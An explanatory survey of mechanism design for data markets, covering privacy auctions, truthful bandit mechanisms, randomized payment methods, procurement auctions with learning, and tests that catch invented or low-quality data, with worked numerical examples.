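"Selling Privacy at Auction" proves that if costs can be arbitrarily high, no auction that asks people for their costs can keep those costs private, compensate everyone for their privacy loss and estimate how many people have a condition better than guessing half. Any better estimate requires the patients' values of ε, which measure privacy loss, to add up to at least ln(4/3), or about 0.29. If every patient's cost per unit of ε, v, is at least a million, the analyst must pay at least about 288,000. The total payment could reveal people's costs, so differential privacy requires that an amount impossible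 under one set of costs be impossible under all of them. For any finite payment, some set of costs is high enough to make it impossible, so the auction can never make a finite payment, even when everyone's actual costs are low.

A cap on costs avoids the impossibility, but people with costs above the cap stay away, which biases the sample. A posted offer causes the same bias. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients are sick. Healthy patients' costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and sick patients' costs between 0 and 3. An offer of 0.6 attracts 480 healthy patients and 40 sick ones, so only 7.7% of the sample is sick instead of 20%. An offer of 1 adds about 350 records, but the share stays at 7.7%. Only an offer of 3, which everyone accepts, removes the bias. A bandit algorithm that learns from acceptances would not detect this bias, because a refusal doesn't reveal whether the patient is sick.

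Researchers also disagree about how to measure privacy costs. *Take it or Leave it* (2012), on surveying people who value their privacy, uses differential privacy, as Ghosh and Roth do. It also mentions proposals to measure how much information the result contains about a person, or to let the cost depend on the result.

### The critical payment

When owners' data differ in value, a platform can buy from the owner who offers the largest surplus, meaning the value of her data minus her cost. Suppose A's data is worth 0.9 and B's is worth 0.7, and they ask 0.3 and 0.2. A offers a surplus of 0.6 and B offers 0.5, so the platform buys from A. It pays her 0.4, the highest ask at which she would still have matched B's surplus, known as the critical payment.

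A gets 0.4 whether she asks 0.1, 0.3 or 0.39. If she asks more than 0.4, she loses the sale. If her true cost were 0.45, she could win by asking 0.35, but she would receive 0.4 and lose 0.05. A therefore does best by asking her true cost, whatever B asks.

### Why learning gives owners a reason to lie

The platform usually has to buy some of each owner's data to learn what it is worth. An owner's asking price then affects whose data the platform samples, and therefore the platform's later estimates and payments.

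Suppose the platform correctly estimates the value of A's data at 0.9, but the 100 records it has bought from B were unusually poor and averaged 0.6. B then seems to offer a surplus of only 0.4, so A's payment rises to 0.5. A wants this mistake to last, and she can prolong it by asking for less. If the platform uses UCB1's bonus and A asks 0.3, it will buy from B again after about 600 purchases in total. If A asks 0.1, it will not do so until about 14,000. A can ask for less than her cost without losing money because the platform still pays her 0.5.

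A better payment formula can't easily fix this. Honesty is optimal for A only if her total payment depends on how much she would have sold at every higher ask. If she had asked for more, the platform would have bought records from B in some rounds, and what it learned from them could have changed its later purchases. The platform never saw those records, so it can't calculate A's payment.

*Characterizing Truthful Multi-Armed Bandit Mechanisms* (Babaioff, Sharma and Slivkins, 2008) analyzes this problem for advertising. Each advertiser bids once for clicks, and a website shows one ad per round to learn how often people click on each. The site sees whether a visitor clicks on that round's ad, but not whether she would have clicked on another.

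Some ad auction mechanisms make no random choices and reward honest bidding whatever the clicks turn out to be. With two advertisers and some mild technical conditions, such a mechanism must ignore the bids in any round whose result can affect later choices. The site must therefore test ads without regard to the bids, and it can't learn from the rounds in which it uses the bids to choose an ad.

This separation makes learning slower. Regret here means lost welfare, where welfare is the total value to everyone involved, so payments cancel out. If the site spends M rounds on tests, it loses about M during them and about 1/√M in each later round. The total loss over T rounds, about M + T/√M, is smallest when M is about T^(2/3), so regret grows like T^(2/3), compared with √T for an ordinary bandit algorithm. The difference is larger when one ad is clearly better than the others, because an ordinary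 algorithm's regret then grows only like log T, while a truthful mechanism's still grows like a power of T.

For more than two advertisers, the proof assumes that a change in one advertiser's bid can't move a round from a second advertiser to a third. Babaioff, Sharma and Slivkins left open whether the T^(2/3) limit holds without this assumption.

In *The Price of Truthfulness for Pay-Per-Click Auctions*, Devanur and Kakade (2009) independently found the same rates for revenue, compared with a site that knows all the click rates and runs a second-price auction. They call the extra factor of T^(1/6), which is about 4.6 for 10,000 rounds and 10 for a million, the "price of truthfulness". Their limit still applies if the auction has a small probability of not being truthful. In *Improved Online Learning Algorithms for CTR Prediction in Ad Auctions*, Feng, Liaw and Zhou achieve a rate of √T for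 advertisers who consider only the current round.

### Randomly changing the asks

A platform can get back to √T by making honesty optimal only on average over its own random choices. Babaioff, Kleinberg and Slivkins (2010), in *Truthful Mechanisms with Implicit Payment Computation*, do this by randomly changing some bids before running the algorithm. For a platform that buys data from owners with costs between 0 and 1, the method works as follows. With a small probability μ, the platform replaces an owner's ask b with a random higher one. It pays her b for every record it buys, and if it has replaced her ask, it adds a bonus of

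(1 − b)/μ

per record. Suppose μ is 1%, and A asks 0.3 in the example where both values are known. She usually receives 0.3, which only covers her cost. If the platform replaces her ask, the new one has about a one-in-seven chance of being at most 0.4. The platform then still buys from her and adds a bonus of 70 per record. On average the bonus is worth 0.01 × 1/7 × 70 = 0.1 per record, so her average payment is about 0.4, the critical payment. The platform never has to calculate the threshold of 0.4, or work out what would have happened at other asks.

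The method works with any algorithm under which a lower ask never reduces an owner's expected sales. *Multi-parameter Mechanisms with Implicit Payment Computation* (2013) notes that the method runs the algorithm only once and that the platform can make the expected welfare loss as small as it likes. Babaioff, Kleinberg and Slivkins also designed a bandit algorithm with the required property and the best possible regret.

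However, payments vary enormously. The platform changes the asks once, at the start, so over 10,000 records A has about a 0.14% chance of a bonus of 700,000 and otherwise only covers her costs. Few owners would accept this gamble, and few platforms could pay the bonus. A larger μ shrinks the bonus but makes the platform buy from the wrong owner more often. Babaioff, Sharma and Slivkins report that Chris Wilkens and Balasubramanian Sivan proved that no method of this kind can improve on this trade-off in the worst case. *Single-Call Mechanisms* (2010) describes the general approach, which calculates payments from the original bids, the changed bids and the result of a single run.

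### Fixing payments early

*Contextual Procurement Auctions with Bandit Learning* (Chen, Feng and Zhao, 2026) studies a platform that buys repeatedly from n suppliers in g different contexts. Each supplier has a fixed cost between 0 and 1 and states one asking price at the start. The platform learns how valuable each supplier is in each context, and it can choose to buy nothing.

The explore-then-commit method first tests suppliers without regard to their asks and pays 1 for each test, which covers any cost. It then fixes its estimates, buys from the supplier with the highest estimated surplus, and uses the same estimates to set the critical payment. Suppliers cannot influence the estimates, so honesty is exactly optimal for them. With n suppliers, g contexts and T rounds, the method runs about (ng)^(1/3) · T^(2/3) tests, and regret grows at the same rate, apart from logarithmic factors.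 For two suppliers, one context and 10,000 rounds, the formula gives about 585 tests.

Their other method, frozen-payment UCB, runs only about √(ngT) tests, or 141 in this case. It uses the tests to set payments that then stay fixed, but keeps using a UCB rule to learn whom to buy from. If suppliers are honest, regret is of order √(ngT), ignoring logarithmic factors.

Suppliers may now gain by lying, because the fixed payments may not match the improving estimates. Suppose A's cost is 0.45, and inaccurate tests have fixed her payment at 0.5 instead of 0.4. If she asks 0.45, the platform will learn that B offers a larger surplus and stop buying from her. If she asks 0.35, it will keep buying, and she will gain 0.05 per record. Errors in the other direction can leave an honest supplier with less than her cost. Under explore-then-commit, the error that raised A's payment would also make her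 seem the better choice, so she would win without lying.

The total gain from lying is at most of order

ng/ρ² + T · √(ng/M),

ignoring logarithmic factors, where M is the number of tests and ρ is a margin. The second term comes from errors in the fixed payments, and the first from rounds in which the UCB rule chooses the wrong supplier. With M close to √T and a large enough margin, the bound grows like T^(3/4). Ignoring constants, this is 1,000 for 10,000 rounds, or 0.1 per round. That is as much as an honest A gains per sale in the original example, so the guarantee says little until there are many more rounds. For a million rounds, it is about 0.03 per round.

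The margin condition requires that, in every context, the best choice beats the next best by at least ρ when the supplier in question is honest. Buying nothing counts as a choice. For the T^(3/4) bound, ρ must be at least of order √(ng · log(2Tng)) · T^(−3/8). With two suppliers and one context, this is about 0.15 for 10,000 rounds and 0.03 for a million, ignoring a constant factor. The margin between A and B is 0.1, which would be too small over 10,000 rounds.

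Chen, Feng and Zhao prove that any method that fixes payments this way faces a similar trade-off. If its regret is close to √T, the possible gain from lying must be of order T^(3/4). Using about T^(2/3) tests reduces the gain to T^(2/3), but regret then grows at that rate too.

They simulated three suppliers and three contexts. For frozen-payment UCB, they also searched for asks that would benefit the suppliers. The table shows average regret.

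| Rounds | Frozen-payment UCB, honest | Frozen-payment UCB, strategic | Explore-then-commit, honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 370 | 805 | 712 |
| 100,000 | 412 | 651 | 1,123 |
| 200,000 | 451 | 455 | 1,786 |
| 1,000,000 | 528 | 531 | 5,235 |

The strategic suppliers knew more than real ones would, because the search could use the results of each simulated run. The figure of 805 has a standard error of 324, so it isn't clear which method was better at 50,000 rounds. The test was also easy for frozen-payment UCB, because the best supplier in each context beat the next best by at least 0.25.

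### What changes when the product is data

Chen, Feng and Zhao have electricity markets in mind, and also mention computing capacity and environmental projects. Applying their model to personal data requires some strong assumptions. An owner's cost must stay the same for the whole trade, although a person may mind the hundredth disclosure more than the first, or mind disclosing some records more than others. The value of her data must not depend on what the platform has already bought, but in crowdsensing it often does. And the platform must get an unbiased measure of each record's value after buying it, although it may learn that value only after training a model on many records together.

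The platform can also have low regret and still pay a lot, because regret counts only lost welfare. Paying 1 for a test record that cost its owner 0.1, for example, doesn't add to regret. The model also leaves out what an ask reveals about the owner, which is the problem behind Ghosh and Roth's impossibility result.

Finally, the owner must not be able to change the data. If the platform can't check quality directly, Chen, Feng and Zhao suggest combining their auctions with methods that compare different people's reports.

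### Catching invented data

Paying data owners per record rewards them for inventing records. *Incentivizing Truthful Submissions in a Data Marketplace for Mean Estimation* (Chen, Clinton and Kandasamy, 2025) studies a broker who sells measurements to buyers estimating an average. Contributors can collect real measurements at a cost or invent them for free. If only one contributor collects data, the broker can't tell real measurements from invented ones.

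The broker therefore asks the cheapest contributor for all the measurements but one, and the second cheapest for the last one. It compares the averages of the two submissions, and reduces each contributor's payment by

(cN²/σ²) · (difference between the averages)²,

where c is her cost per measurement, N is the number the broker asked her for, and σ² is the known variance of a measurement. If she takes only n real measurements, her sampling error adds cN²/n to the expected deduction. With c = 1 and N = 99, taking all 99 costs her 99 plus an expected deduction of 99, for a total of 198. If she takes only 50 and invents the rest without changing the average, she saves 49 on collection, but the total rises to 246. Taking 120 would cost her about 202. A fixed amount in her payment makes up for the deduction she can expect if she is honest.

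The only welfare loss is the extra cost of buying one measurement from the second contributor. Chen, Clinton and Kandasamy prove that no mechanism can do better in an equilibrium where contributors report their data truthfully.

However, comparing 99 measurements with just one makes the payment very unpredictable. In this example its standard deviation is about 14,000, although the data cost only 99 to collect, and contributors may even have to pay the broker. Buyers share this risk, because their prices change by the same total amount. If each contributor collected 50 measurements at a cost of 1 each, the standard deviation would fall to about 141. Chen, Clinton and Kandasamy recommend an equal split when contributors have the same costs. If their costs differ, an equal split means buying more of the data at the higher cost.

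Honesty is optimal only if the other contributor is honest too. Two contributors who agreed to send the same invented average would avoid both the work and the deduction. Chen, Clinton and Kandasamy prove that this weakness is unavoidable, because nobody collects any data in a mechanism that gives each contributor a best strategy regardless of what the others do. The broker must also know contributors' costs, so the method can't replace an auction.

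### Buying data of unknown quality

In *Buying Data of Unknown Quality* (Hu, Wainwright and Bates, 2026), sellers report both their costs and the quality of their data. The buyer wants to estimate a number and measures quality by V, which in simple cases is the variance of a single sample. An estimate from n samples has an expected squared error of V/n. The buyer scores each seller by multiplying her price per sample by her V, which gives the price per unit of information, and buys from the seller with the lowest score.

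Suppose a careful lab has a cost of 2 per sample and a variance of 1, while a sloppy lab has a cost of 1 and a variance of 4. Their scores (cost times variance) are 2 and 4, so the careful lab wins with the lower score. The buyer pays it 4 per sample, the price at which its score would equal the sloppy lab's. The number of samples ordered depends on how much the buyer values accuracy. If the buyer orders 50, the careful lab receives 200 and makes a profit of 100. Reporting costs honestly is optimal for the labs when the buyer knows the variances.

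When it doesn't, sellers exaggerate the quality of their data. If the careful lab claims a variance of 0.5, the rule sets a price of 8 per sample and a quantity of only 25. The lab still receives 200 while its costs fall to 50, and the buyer's expected error doubles. The sloppy lab could also claim a variance of 1 and take the sale from an honest careful lab.

Hu, Wainwright and Bates therefore add a test after delivery. The buyer estimates the variance from the samples and pays nothing if the estimate is higher than the seller claimed. A perfect test would make honesty optimal again. But an ordinary estimate is above the true variance about half the time, so an honest, careful lab would receive 200 only half the time and would just cover its costs of 100 on average. With a more lenient test that fails honest sellers only 5% of the time, the lab would gain 90 on average.

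Such a test also lets small exaggerations through. Still, Hu, Wainwright and Bates prove that as orders grow, sellers can do almost as well as possible with nearly honest reports. These reports slightly understate quality to reduce the risk of failing the test, and slightly overstate costs to make up for the remaining risk. If errors in the estimated variance are well behaved, the distortions shrink roughly in proportion to √(log n / n).

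They also simulated sellers of image labels, using a public dataset of human answers. The sellers differed in how many independent labels they provided per image, which is hard to check because a seller can reuse labels. Without a test, a seller did best by claiming as many as possible. With a test, the best claim was much closer to the truth. The lenient test worked better than the strict one, which made sellers understate their quality. They assumed that the other sellers were honest and that the seller reported her true cost.

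With this method, the buyer uses only one seller and so can't check for bias against other sources. The method also assumes that the samples are real. If the test measures only variance, a seller could pass it by inventing numbers that are close together. Chen, Clinton and Kandasamy's comparison of two contributors could detect the invented numbers, but only if the broker already knew the contributors' costs.
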